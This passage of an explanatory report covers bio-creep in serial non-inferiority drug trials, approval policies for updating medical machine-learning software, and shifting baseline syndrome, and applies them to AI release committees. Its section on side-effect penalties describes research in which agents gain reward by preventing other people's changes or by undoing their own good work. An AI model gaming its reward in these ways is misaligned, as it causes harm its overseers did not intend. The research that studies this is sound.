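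Bio-creep was rare when the researchers assumed that each drug worked equally well in every trial, an assumption statisticians call constancy. In the worst combination, 6% of series included the approval of an ineffective drug. Bio-creep became more common when the researchers instead assumed that the drugs worked only in some patients, whose share of trial participants fell from 95% to 45% over the series. The table gives the highest rate in any combination for each setting, in trials that stopped after 100 events.

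| Setting | Series approving an ineffective drug | Series approving a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs work equally well in every trial | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Share of patients who benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Share who benefit falls steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Share falls, and new drugs resemble the current standard | 23.3% | 18.8% |
| As above, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the standard's effect | 44.0% | 35.9% |

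Fleming uses the antibiotic vancomycin to explain why constancy matters. Suppose bacteria have become resistant to vancomycin since the trials that showed it was effective. A new antibiotic that does nothing would then look as good as vancomycin, the comparator, because neither works, and the old trials would make both seem effective. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) lists other ways the constancy assumption can fail, including advances in the patients' other care and changes in diagnostic criteria.

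How the simulation generated new drugs also made a large difference. In one combination, the researchers drew new drugs from a fixed range, and none of the 1,000 series led to an ineffective approval. When they centred the range slightly below the current standard drug, 23.3% of series did. The second method is a better model of software, since developers often make a new version by modifying the current one and keep its losses.

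Larger trials reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. With five times as many events per trial, the 16.3% in the table fell to 10.2%.

Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015), in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, found that the risk of bio-creep may be great even when the constancy assumption holds. Their finding differs from others mostly because they defined harm differently. They counted an approval as harmful if the new drug lost too much of the standard drug's benefit, as with a pneumonia antibiotic that works but is meaningfully worse than the best one available. By that standard, a series of trials can do harm long before it produces a useless drug. Their definition is closer to the concern about AI releases, where people may object to a large increase in risk even if the system is still better than nothing.

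### Choosing from noisy results

The best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true effect. Suppose five drugs all have a true cure rate of 80%, and each trial's estimate has a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the five estimates will average about 83.5%. If the next margin is set as a share of that drug's apparent benefit, it will be too wide.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson found signs of this in one setting, where 19 of 1,000 series led to an ineffective drug. In those 19, the first trial had overestimated the first drug's effect by more than usual, giving an average ratio of about 1.93 when the true ratio was at most 1.5. Before any correction for uncertainty, allowing the next drug to lose half of that inflated effect would let through a drug with a true ratio of only 1.08. With an accurate estimate, the minimum would be 1.22.

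To test whether the system could be exploited, the researchers also simulated two ways of choosing the comparator. One used the approved drug with the best estimated effect, and the other used the drug that would make it easiest for a useless one to pass. Both produced almost the same rates of bio-creep, because the features that make a comparator easy to match tend to offset each other. Choosing the drug with the best estimated effect therefore did little extra damage in their model, though the analysis allowed for uncertainty.

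People can also choose which evidence to count. Fleming describes a trial that compared the cancer drug pemetrexed with an older drug, docetaxel. Earlier trials had made four comparisons of docetaxel with control treatments, involving nearly 600 patients. The new trial's designers used only one of these comparisons, leaving out five-sixths of the patients, and Fleming notes that including them would have made pemetrexed look substantially less impressive. The designers may have had a fair reason, since the comparison they used had the same dose of docetaxel as the new trial, but they already knew the earlier results when they chose it.

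Poorly run trials add to the problem by making two drugs look more alike than they are. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%.

Most proposed remedies keep a connection to the original evidence. Fleming describes one in which researchers base the margin on the lowest plausible estimate of the comparator's benefit. For a trial of the blood thinner bivalirudin, earlier studies suggested that patients without the standard drug had 1.82 times the odds of death, a heart attack or an urgent repeat procedure, but the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 1.40. Preserving half of that smaller benefit gives a margin of 1.19. Bivalirudin's measured result was 1.09, but the true figure could have been as high as 1.32, which is above the margin,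 so the drug did not pass. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's own placebo-controlled trials.

Researchers can sometimes avoid bio-creep by running a single trial instead of a series. For example, to find out how far they can shorten a course of treatment, they could test all the lengths in one trial rather than test each length against the last one that passed. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* takes this approach.

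### Feng's model of software updates

Software makes bio-creep easier because developers can update it quickly and often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" medical algorithms, which could not change afterwards. In 2019 it proposed letting companies agree a procedure for future changes in advance and then follow it without seeking further approval. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) tested several such procedures in simulations.

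They began with a rule for when one version is an acceptable replacement for another. Let *mₖ*(*f*) be the score of version *f* on measure *k*, where higher is better, and let *εₖ* be the tolerance for that measure. Version *g* is an acceptable update to *f* if:

- *mₖ*(*g*) ≥ *mₖ*(*f*) − *εₖ* on every measure, so that no loss exceeds the tolerance, and
- *mₖ*(*g*) > *mₖ*(*f*) on at least one measure, so that something improves.

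In the simulations, the software detects a disease. The two measures are sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears), each with a tolerance of 5 percentage points.

This rule is stricter than an ordinary non-inferiority test because it requires some improvement, but like "not noticeably worse than", it is not transitive. Two versions can even be acceptable updates to each other. If one has 80% sensitivity and 76% specificity, and the other has 76% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a developer could switch between them indefinitely and get approval each time.

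The researchers then compared policies that apply the rule with different baselines. Under Reset, a new version has to be an acceptable update to the last approved version. Under Baseline, it has to be an acceptable update to the original. Under BAC, short for "bad approval count", it has to be an acceptable update to every version approved so far. If the tests never made mistakes, each policy would guarantee a different minimum score after *n* updates:

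| Policy | Lowest possible score on a measure |
|---|---|
| Reset | Original score − *nε* |
| Baseline | Original score − *ε* |
| BAC | Best score of any approved version − *ε* |

Reset has the same weakness as a chain of drug trials. Baseline limits the total loss, but only relative to the start of the series. BAC's minimum rises whenever an approved version sets a new best score, and never falls.

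Real tests make mistakes, and more tests bring more chances of a wrong approval. BAC therefore also limits the expected number of bad approvals, meaning approvals of a version that is not an acceptable update to all of its predecessors. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 over any window of 15 time steps. Each proposal uses up some of the permitted error, and the developer gets it back once the proposal falls outside the window. If the permitted error is spread evenly, the limit allows each proposal an error rate of a little over 1%, compared with 5% under Reset.

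Comparing a proposal with older versions does not use up extra error budget. The policy tests the proposal against the oldest approved version first, then each newer one in turn, and stops at the first failure. A bad proposal can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it ought to fail, so its chance of approval is no higher than the error rate for a single test.

### Gradual decline

In one simulation, the developer's proposals slowly get worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that this could happen with good intentions, for example if a company wants to make its software simpler or cheaper to run. Each proposal loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other compared with the currently approved version, and the two measures take turns. If the original scored 80% on both, the first few updates would look like this:

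| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable update to the last version? | Acceptable update to the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | – | – |
| 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 76.25% | 80% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% | Yes | No |

Every update improves something, and no loss comes near the 5-point tolerance. Yet after two updates, the software is worse than the original on both measures. It fails the comparison with the original even though the total loss is only 1.25 points, because no improvement offsets that loss.

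In the simulations, average sensitivity after 200 time steps was 0.715 under Reset, 0.779 under Baseline and 0.778 under BAC, compared with 0.788 if nothing changed. Specificity fell by similar amounts. Reset approved about nine updates, while Baseline and BAC approved about one each. Under Reset, sensitivity fell by more than 7 percentage points, which exceeds the tolerance for a single update. For every 1,000 patients with the disease, the software would miss about 73 more than the original did.

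### Quality that rises and falls

Feng and colleagues thought it more realistic for a company to submit a mix of good and bad updates. In another simulation, proposals improved for 15 time steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. This time the fixed baseline did badly.

| Policy | Final sensitivity, gradual decline | Final sensitivity, rising and falling quality | Versions approved, rising and falling quality |
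|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.788 | 0.697 | 1.0 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 | 43.4 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 | 3.7 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 | 2.9 |

The original version was mediocre here, so once the software had improved, a later version could lose most of that improvement and still pass Baseline. A version with a sensitivity of 0.75 is far better than the original at 0.697, even if patients have already used one at 0.80. Baseline approved about 42 updates, both good and bad, and average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.766, hardly better than the 0.762 from approving everything.

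Reset worked well because it blocked proposals that improved neither sensitivity nor specificity. The two measures ended up almost equal under every policy, which suggests that they rose and fell together. A declining proposal would then have been worse than the current version on both, so Reset would have blocked it. The same rule explains why Reset failed in the gradual decline. In this model, a moving baseline allows a steady decline only when each loss comes with a gain elsewhere. AI releases often involve this trade-off, since a new model may be slightly riskier but more useful.

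Neither a fixed nor a moving baseline is therefore safer in general. Later gains can disappear under a fixed baseline, which protects only the starting level. A moving baseline protects recent gains but still allows a decline through a series of trade-offs. In these two simulations, BAC avoids both problems by keeping every earlier approved version as a baseline.

### What BAC costs, and when it fails

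BAC approves good updates more slowly because it requires stronger evidence. Feng and colleagues measured this in a simulation in which every proposal is 4% better than the current version on both measures. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a specificity of about 0.80, but BAC took longer to reach it. Average specificity over the whole period was 0.682 with no updates, 0.753 under BAC, 0.770 under Reset, and 0.790 when everything was approved immediately. BAC therefore delivered about four-fifths of Reset's average benefit. Immediate approval did best because the simulation included no bad updates.

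The drawback was similar when the developer only retrained the software on more data. Average sensitivity was 0.825 under BAC and 0.840 under Reset, while final sensitivity was about 0.95 under both. A cautious policy can catch up in such cases because, even if it misses several small improvements, the developer will eventually propose one large enough to detect. Patients still used a worse version of the software in the meantime.

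The researchers also tried a variant called BABR, which lets developers earn extra error budget by proving that a version is clearly better than the previous benchmark. It rewards proven improvements rather than approvals because a developer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions that are acceptable updates to each other. In the simulation of rapid improvement, its average specificity was 0.757, only slightly better than BAC's.

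BAC depends on past data being a good guide to the future. It worked when performance rose and fell, provided the ranking of versions stayed the same. It failed when the ranking changed often, because a version that was worse on average could look better for a while and be approved. Specificity ended at 0.632 under BAC, compared with 0.772 if nothing changed. That 14-point gap partly reflects when the simulation stopped, since performance was fluctuating. Averaged over the whole period, the gap was 2.4 points. It is hard to define a bad approval in such conditions, because how good an update looks may change from month to month.

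If BAC had to control errors indefinitely, instead of renewing its budget after 15 time steps, the budget would run down until almost no updates could be approved. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

### Later work on approval policies

Locked software can also perform worse over time. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) used the records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2009 to 2019 to simulate a model that predicts deaths in hospital. When the first version was left unchanged, its average error score rose from 0.08 to 0.10. With data from the review site Yelp, a locked model's error in predicting star ratings rose from 0.85 to 1.15 over about a decade. A developer who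 rejects every update therefore also allows errors to grow, even though no one has approved the increase.

Feng's solution was an approval policy that adapts to new data. It starts with a range of strategies, from approving every update immediately to refusing to use any version. After each batch, it gives more weight to the strategies that would have performed well. The software can also abstain from making a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty.

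The cost of abstaining gives the policy a fixed reference point without tying it to an old version. If abstaining costs *δ* and the tolerance is *ε*, Feng shows how to keep the average error over the whole period at or below *δ* + *ε*, provided conditions change only a limited amount at each step. The tolerance applies once to the whole series, so it does not grow with the number of updates, but it can still be large. In the simulations, *ε* was 60% of *δ*, so the guarantee allowed an average error of up to 1.6 times the cost of abstaining.

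On the hospital data, Feng's method kept the average error around 0.08. Approving every update immediately did better, at 0.075, because conditions changed slowly and retraining helped. Feng still considered this approach too risky in practice, since nobody would know in advance that the updates would be good. The learning policy gradually moved towards immediate approval as evidence for it grew.

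When good data is scarce, a developer has to use the same test set for many updates. The developer can then learn from past results which changes suit that set, so later versions score well without being better. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that included FDA researchers, limits this by telling the developer only whether each update passed. The developer's next proposal can still depend on every earlier result, so ten updates allow for 1,023 possible tests. The usual correction divides the permitted error among all of them, which makes it very hard for any update to pass. The paper's procedures reuse the error allowance from successful updates and account for how similar the versions are. They approved substantially more good updates while still controlling the error rate.

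A regulator can use the procedures with either baseline, requiring each update to beat the original or the latest approved version. Requiring an improvement on the latest version removes the tolerance that is the main cause of bio-creep. It would also block an update that is cheaper or easier to use but no more accurate.

### Baselines for an AI agent's side effects

AI safety researchers faced a similar choice in the late 2010s, when they were trying to stop an agent from causing damage on the way to its goal. They wanted to reduce the agent's reward whenever it changed the world more than necessary, which required a baseline for measuring the change. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, scored a side effect by how much harder it became to reach other possible states of the world than it would have been from the baseline. They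 considered three baselines, each with its own weakness:

| Baseline | What the agent's effects are measured against | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | It can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this step | It misses harm that would also happen if the agent did nothing |

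The test environments were small grids in which a few objects could move. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. With a starting-state baseline, the agent loses reward when the sushi disappears, so it has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the diner eats it. The inaction baseline avoids this, because the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway.

In another environment, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so a penalty for any difference from that outcome gives the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. A stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive because doing nothing after the rescue leaves the vase safe.

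Stepwise inaction is a weak baseline when doing nothing is dangerous. If the agent is driving a car, letting go of the wheel may cause a crash, so the penalty does not apply to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggested a better default, such as following the road, but noted that it is hard to define one that works for every task.

Of the three baselines, stepwise inaction is the most like the moving baseline in release decisions, since it resets to the present each time. However, a penalty applies to every small change, while a tolerance allows any change below the limit. An agent that causes a hundred small harms is penalized for all of them, provided that each harm appears at the step that causes it. Harm that an earlier action has already set in motion becomes part of the next baseline, and the agent is no longer penalized for it.

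Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a related penalty based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, and in 2020 they tested it in SafeLife, a larger environment based on the Game of Life. Researchers also discussed using as the baseline what people expect the agent to do. That would handle the driving example well, because people expect other drivers to keep steering. But expectations are hard to program, and they change with experience. If people became used to reckless driving, it would no longer count as harm under this baseline.

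## Field and laboratory evidence on how people perceive gradual change

A baseline that rests on people's expectations moves only if people get used to gradual change. Pauly thought even experts do. Since 1995, ecologists and psychologists have looked for the effect in fishing villages, bird surveys, social media posts and laboratories. They have often found it, but some of the groups that don't show it resemble release committees more than fishers do.

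### Pauly's anecdotes

In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, Pauly argued that fisheries scientists take the stocks they find at the start of their careers as the baseline and measure later changes from there. By the time the next generation starts work, stocks have fallen further, and the newcomers take these smaller stocks as their baseline. Each generation therefore sees only part of the decline and sets its recovery targets too low.

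Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 2% a year, and the scientists who study it have 30-year careers. Each scientist sees the stock fall by about 45%. After three successive careers it has fallen by 84%, but no single scientist has seen a loss of that size.

Pauly's evidence consisted mainly of stories, and he offered no survey or measurements of what scientists believed. One story was about a colleague's grandfather, who fished between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets, which annoyed him because nobody would buy the tuna. Pauly wanted his field to treat such stories as data, much as astronomers use ancient records of comets and supernovae. His claim was about scientists, but most of the researchers who tested it studied people who fish, farm or hunt.

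### Fishers and photographs

In 2005, marine researchers published a survey of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. They asked which once-productive species and fishing sites were now depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers did. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs.

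Some of this gap would exist even if nobody's idea of normal had changed, because a fisher with a 50-year career has had more time to see sites fail and to set a personal record than one with a ten-year career. The young fishers' ignorance of past conditions is better evidence for Pauly's idea. Few of them realised that large fish had ever been common, or that sites near the shore had been productive, although older people in the same communities remembered both.

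McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured fish in photographs of catches from Key West. Boat crews there hang the day's largest fish on a board, and a local photographer took pictures of these displays from 1956 to 1985. McClenachan took similar photographs in 2007 and used the boards, which were still the same size, as a scale to measure 1,275 fish. The average trophy fish weighed 19.9 kg in the late 1950s and 2.3 kg in 2007, a fall of 88%. But the price of a trip barely changed, staying between $40 and $48 in 2007 dollars, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Old photographs show decline in predatory fish stocks*.

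The photographs are good evidence of a real change but don't show much about how anyone perceived it. The passengers may have lowered their standards, but McClenachan did not ask them, and people may pay for a day at sea whatever they catch.

They also show how a monitoring programme could miss such a change. The average length fell mainly because small snappers had replaced large groupers and sharks in the catch. Within most groups of fish, individuals had not become significantly shorter. Someone who recorded only the length of snappers would have missed the decline. A developer that repeats one test on every model could similarly miss a shift from one kind of harm to another.

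Even the 1950s are a late baseline for Florida, because reef sharks had been declining since the 1930s and commercial boats had fished for large groupers since the 1880s. McClenachan also notes that longer records generally show larger losses. Every nesting green turtle population with at least 40 years of observations was below 40% of its historical size, while estimates for populations with shorter records varied widely.

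### Two kinds of forgetting

In 2009, Sarah Papworth and colleagues wrote that for a proper test of shifting baseline syndrome, the environment must really have changed, and the changes people report must agree with independent records. Otherwise, older people's memories of a better past that never existed would count as evidence for the syndrome.

Papworth and colleagues also separated generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what older people experienced, from personal amnesia, in which people forget what they experienced themselves. In a small survey about birds around a Yorkshire village, they found signs of both. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, place these beside two other errors. All four could affect someone who reviews AI releases:

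| Error | What happens | How it could affect a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Generational amnesia | People never learn about conditions before their time | A new reviewer does not know how the early models behaved |
| Personal amnesia | People come to believe that things were always as they are now | A long-serving reviewer thinks today's failure rate is the usual one |
| Change blindness | People do not notice a change as it happens | A reviewer misses a slow rise in failures |
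| Memory illusion | People misremember the size, timing or direction of a change | A reviewer remembers the first model as safer than it was |

These errors need different remedies. Telling newcomers about the past corrects generational amnesia, but only if the people telling them remember it accurately. Written records help with both kinds of amnesia.

Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, used large online questionnaires to ask the British public about long-term changes in ten bird species, and found evidence of the syndrome, mostly of the generational kind. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), only a few participants showed personal amnesia, meaning they knew how common the birds were now but remembered no change. For the house sparrow and the tree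 pipit, older participants were more likely to know about the decline and more likely to support conservation. Older people may favour conservation for other reasons, but the correlation fits Pauly's worry that people will not try to restore what they do not know they have lost.

Soga and Gaston suggest in their 2018 review, *Shifting baseline syndrome*, that the syndrome can reinforce itself. People who expect less of nature may do less to protect it, so the next generation starts from a worse state and expects even less.

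### How common the syndrome is

The same two ecologists, Soga and Gaston, later reviewed the evidence in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2024). They found 73 studies, with 77 separate results, that compared the perceptions of people of different ages or levels of experience.

| Subject | Older people had the higher baseline | Unclear | Younger people had the higher baseline |
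|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Depletion of fish and other resources | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All subjects | 55 | 13 | 9 |

Soga and Gaston report that 86% of the results fit the syndrome, excluding unclear ones. Including those lowers the figure to 71%. For climate change, it is 57%. Selection may partly explain the nearly perfect score for fish and other resources, because fisheries researchers often set out to find an effect of age and may not have published when they found none.

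The count also gives a tiny difference in a small sample the same weight as a large difference in a big one. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who thought water quality and supply had declined was over 70% lower among the young than among the old. Other studies found almost no difference. The review includes both studies that asked people how much their environment had changed and studies that asked what they considered normal. In the first kind, a 25-year-old may accurately report less change than a 70-year-old because they have lived through less of it.

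Every study in the review questioned people once, and none followed the same population over time, so they cannot establish that a population's norms fell. The young people in these surveys may come to think like their elders as they gain experience. Soga and Gaston consider it unlikely that false memories explain much of the pattern, since almost all the studies took place where the environment was getting worse. Few studies had detailed records to check each person's answers against.

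Gao and colleagues did have such records for a few measures. They surveyed 1,018 people about Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin in north-eastern China, and compared the answers with official data. Conditions there had worsened and then improved. The river, for example, had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020.

Most respondents correctly described how green space, water quality and the number of fish species had changed. Those who had known the area longer knew more about it, but age made no significant difference. Some people who had lived through the decline reported only the improvement, which Gao and colleagues classify as personal amnesia. Respondents had more trouble remembering dates, and 48% chose the wrong year for the start of a wetland's restoration.

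People who had lived in the old town or visited it regularly tended to know less about the area's present condition. One retired engineer said he used to go there for work and had no reason to go now. Similarly, a reviewer who knows the early models well may have stopped paying attention to what the current ones do.

### Groups that kept their baseline

Pauly's original claim was about scientists. In 2016 a researcher tested it on 54 experts on the coral reefs of the Florida Keys, nearly all of them professional scientists. Of those over 60, 96% had seen a Florida reef dominated by *Acropora*, a genus of branching corals that has since declined steeply, while 70% of those under 40 never had.

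On average, experts under 60 and experts over 60 both chose the reef of 44 years earlier, about 1972, as the standard for restoration. If scientists took their baseline from their early careers, the younger ones should have chosen a more recent and more damaged reef. The average baseline for living coral was about 33% of the reef's surface, again with little difference between age groups. Individual answers ranged from 12 to 126 years earlier, excluding one extreme answer, but the variation did not follow age.

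The experts' sources explain much of this. Only 17% said they had relied on their own observations. Most had used the earliest published surveys, which date from the 1970s, and few had used older historical evidence. This gave young and old experts the same baseline, but it dated from the start of data collection, when the reef may already have changed. A written record can therefore stop a baseline from shifting further without correcting earlier shifts.

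Another team interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England. More experienced people did not give significantly different figures for the current, maximum or target numbers of any of the six species. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a small effect, but they calculated that the effect they observed would make little practical difference even if a larger sample confirmed it. For one species, the less experienced people appeared to have higher standards than the more experienced.

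People can also avoid shifting baselines without written records. *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) reports on two rural communities in north-eastern Brazil, one beside a badly degraded forest and the other beside a forest that a sugar company protects from fire and logging. The researchers asked 210 adults whether ten medicinal trees and shrubs had become more or less common since their childhood or since they first encountered the plants. Perceptions were fairly similar across age groups, although the researchers had expected older people to report more change, especially beside the degraded forest.

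Residents had also taught one another how to use the plants, and da Silva and colleagues found that this teaching network looked more resilient beside the guarded forest, where people could still find the plants. The study covered only two communities, so it cannot show whether the forest's condition was the cause. But the result suggests that younger people can learn about change from those around them.

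### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

AI developers may release several models in a year, so human generations are too long a unit for studying shifting baselines in AI. Reactions to weather give a better idea of how fast an individual's sense of normal can change. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues analysed about two billion US Twitter posts from 2014 to 2016 in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019). They measured how often people in each county mentioned the weather when temperatures were unusual for that place and time of year.

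People commented less on an unusual temperature if their county had experienced similar ones in recent years. Their sense of normal weather came mostly from the period between two and eight years earlier, and older history had little influence.

A baseline of this kind can hide a steady trend indefinitely. If the temperature rises by *r* degrees a year, and people compare it with the average of the years from two to eight years ago, the middle of that period is five years back. Therefore:

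perceived anomaly = current temperature − recent average = 5*r*

If the temperature rises by 0.03°C a year, people perceive an anomaly of 0.15°C every year, even after 80 years, when the total rise is 2.4°C. Moore and colleagues found much the same in climate projections, where temperatures measured against the moving baseline stayed close to normal throughout the 21st century despite large absolute increases.

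They also used software to rate the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures continued to make people's posts more negative even after people had stopped remarking on the weather. Similarly, a fault in an AI system may bother users as much as ever after they stop complaining about it.

Twitter posts measure what people find worth mentioning, which is different from what they know. Someone can know that the climate has warmed and still not post about a mild day in February. Twitter users are also not typical of the population. The study's estimate of two to eight years is therefore best read as how long people keep talking about unusual weather.

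Moore and colleagues call their result a "boiling frog" effect, although real frogs in slowly heated water become restless and try to escape, and they succeed if the container allows it.

### When problems become rarer

People's standards can also become stricter. In 2018, the psychologist David Levari and colleagues reported a series of experiments in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In the simplest, volunteers looked at 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time and said whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range, but for some volunteers that share later fell to 6%. As blue dots became rarer, these volunteers began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

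As blue dots became rarer, people's idea of blue broadened, even when the researchers warned them about the change, asked them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

Another experiment more closely resembled a release decision. Volunteers acted as an ethics committee and decided which proposed studies scientists should be allowed to carry out. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the volunteers rejected more of the borderline ones.

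People judge each case against others they have seen recently, so their standards shift in different directions depending on whether a problem is becoming more or less common. In Levari's ethics experiment, serious problems became less common, and people began to count milder ones as serious. In a declining fishery, empty nets become more common, and people reserve the word "depleted" for worse and worse cases. This explains why the scientists Pauly described became more tolerant, which seems at first to contradict Levari's result.

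A reviewer who always flagged the worst tenth of each model's answers would flag the same share whether successive models got better or worse, and so would see no change. Real reviewers are not this rigid, but a partial version of this habit would lead them to underestimate change in either direction.

Standards for AI releases could therefore become too strict for one risk and too lenient for another at the same time. If developers nearly eliminate offensive language, reviewers may start to object to mild rudeness. If models make convincing false statements more often, reviewers may come to see all but the worst as ordinary. However, Levari's volunteers made hundreds of judgements in a single session, so the experiments do not show whether the same shift builds up or fades over months of occasional meetings.

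### Gradual change on a screen

People can miss a gradual change even while looking straight at it. In 2000, the psychologists Daniel Simons, Steven Franconeri and Rodney Reimer showed volunteers photographs in which an object slowly appeared, disappeared or changed colour. Many volunteers missed the changes, which were large enough that people would easily have seen them if they had happened at once. In one of the two experiments, people noticed more changes when a blank screen separated the original picture from the altered one than when the picture changed gradually.

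In a 2004 study, Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson showed viewers pictures of scenes that turned by one degree each time they reappeared. Viewers often accepted a clearly different view as the same scene they had started with.

These experiments apply only loosely to AI releases, because few people judge a system by watching it continuously as it changes. The closest equivalent to a participant may be an employee who uses every test version of a model during development and forms a general impression of it. That employee could miss a change that is obvious to someone who has used only the first and last versions.

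Showing people a chart of the whole period does not entirely solve the problem, because some charts make the same trend look more serious than others do. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Grace Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 799 people. Some participants saw a town's average winter temperatures over several decades, while others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. Both charts reflected the same warming, but those who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change higher, at about 7.5 out of 10 compared with 6.6.

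The yes-or-no data seem to work by creating an illusion. In follow-up experiments, people tended to see a sudden shift from years when the lake froze to years when it did not, though the underlying trend was gradual. Liu and colleagues found the same main result with data from real lakes.

An AI developer could use this approach by listing a fixed set of dangerous tasks and recording whether each model can complete them. Seeing tasks change from "no" to "yes" over several releases would probably alarm a committee more than seeing an average score rise from 31 to 34 to 38. It would also lose information, because a model that almost completes a task would look the same as one that makes no progress. Yes-or-no data led Liu's participants to rate impact higher, but impact has no correct rating, so the experiments don't show that people otherwise take a trend too lightly. A committee could reasonably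 ask for both the yes-or-no results and the average scores.

### From fishers to release committees

No published study appears to have followed a release committee to see whether its standards shift. The closest comparisons are the reef scientists and the bird managers, who also make professional judgements and can look up old measurements. Both groups kept a fairly stable baseline. The fishers had to rely on memory and conversation, so a well-documented company would probably see smaller shifts than the large differences found between generations of fishers.

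However, records protect a committee only if it uses them. OpenAI still had the May model's credibility score when it gave weight to the largest GPT-2's small increase over the August model. A committee can do the equivalent of reading the old surveys by putting the first model's results beside the latest ones in the document it discusses. Those results must also come from the same test. If developers replace their tests whenever models become too capable for them, the old scores remain on file but can no longer be used to measure how much has changed.

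Turnover could create generations of staff within a few years. A committee that replaces a fifth of its members each year has only about half of its original members after three years. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, it would have considered about 30 rounds of releases by then. The Harbin survey suggests that members' baselines depend on how long they have followed the models rather than on their age, so a 50-year-old who joined last month may have as recent a baseline as a new graduate.

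It is harder to say how fast a member's own sense of normal would shift. If the pace depends on calendar time, as the weather study might suggest, a reviewer in late 2026 would compare new models mostly with those from 2018 to 2024, a baseline old enough to show a great deal of change. If it depends on the number of examples a person has seen, as in Levari's dot study, someone who reads thousands of model answers could acquire a new baseline in weeks.

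Levari's ethics experiment is probably most relevant to judgements made without numbers, such as whether a model's deception is "concerning" or its alignment risk "very low". A committee could check whether its use of these words has changed by mixing some cases from earlier releases into each review, without dates or model names, and asking members to rate them again. If they now rate as acceptable a two-year-old answer that the committee once called concerning, the standard has moved, and members can discuss whether they had a good reason to move it. Exam boards use a similar method when they slip scripts with agreed marks into an examiner's pile.

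## The record of drug, device and environmental regulation

AI developers have staged releases for only a few years, but regulators in other fields have spent decades approving products and projects by comparing them with what came before. Drugs tested this way do not seem to have become worse on average. But a long chain of such comparisons between medical devices led to a hip implant that injured many patients. Lawmakers have tried several ways to make officials consider the total effect on rivers and air.

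### Bio-creep in real drug trials

If companies often used non-inferiority trials to win approval for slightly worse drugs, the new treatments in those trials would do worse than the standard ones on average. Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues (2010), in *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials*, checked this using 175 comparisons from 170 published trials. They put every result on one scale, where a figure above 1 means the standard treatment did better. The combined figure was 0.994, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.978 to 1.010. For the 130 comparisons in which the new treatment was judged non-inferior, it was 0.995.

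The trials' designers would have accepted much larger losses. Where Soonawala and colleagues could work out the margin, its median was 1.31, which allows bad outcomes to become almost a third more common. On average, bad outcomes were no more common with the new treatments.

Published trials may give too favourable a picture of new treatments, because unpublished trials are more likely to favour the standard treatment. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, therefore started from a public register of trials. They found results for 63 of the 74 completed trials, some only in company reports or press releases. The average effect favoured the new treatments, and they concluded that bio-creep was "not imminent, at least on average". *Including non-inferiority trials in meta-analyses of chronic medical conditions* also reports no significant difference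 in effect size between non-inferiority trials and trials designed to show that a treatment is better.

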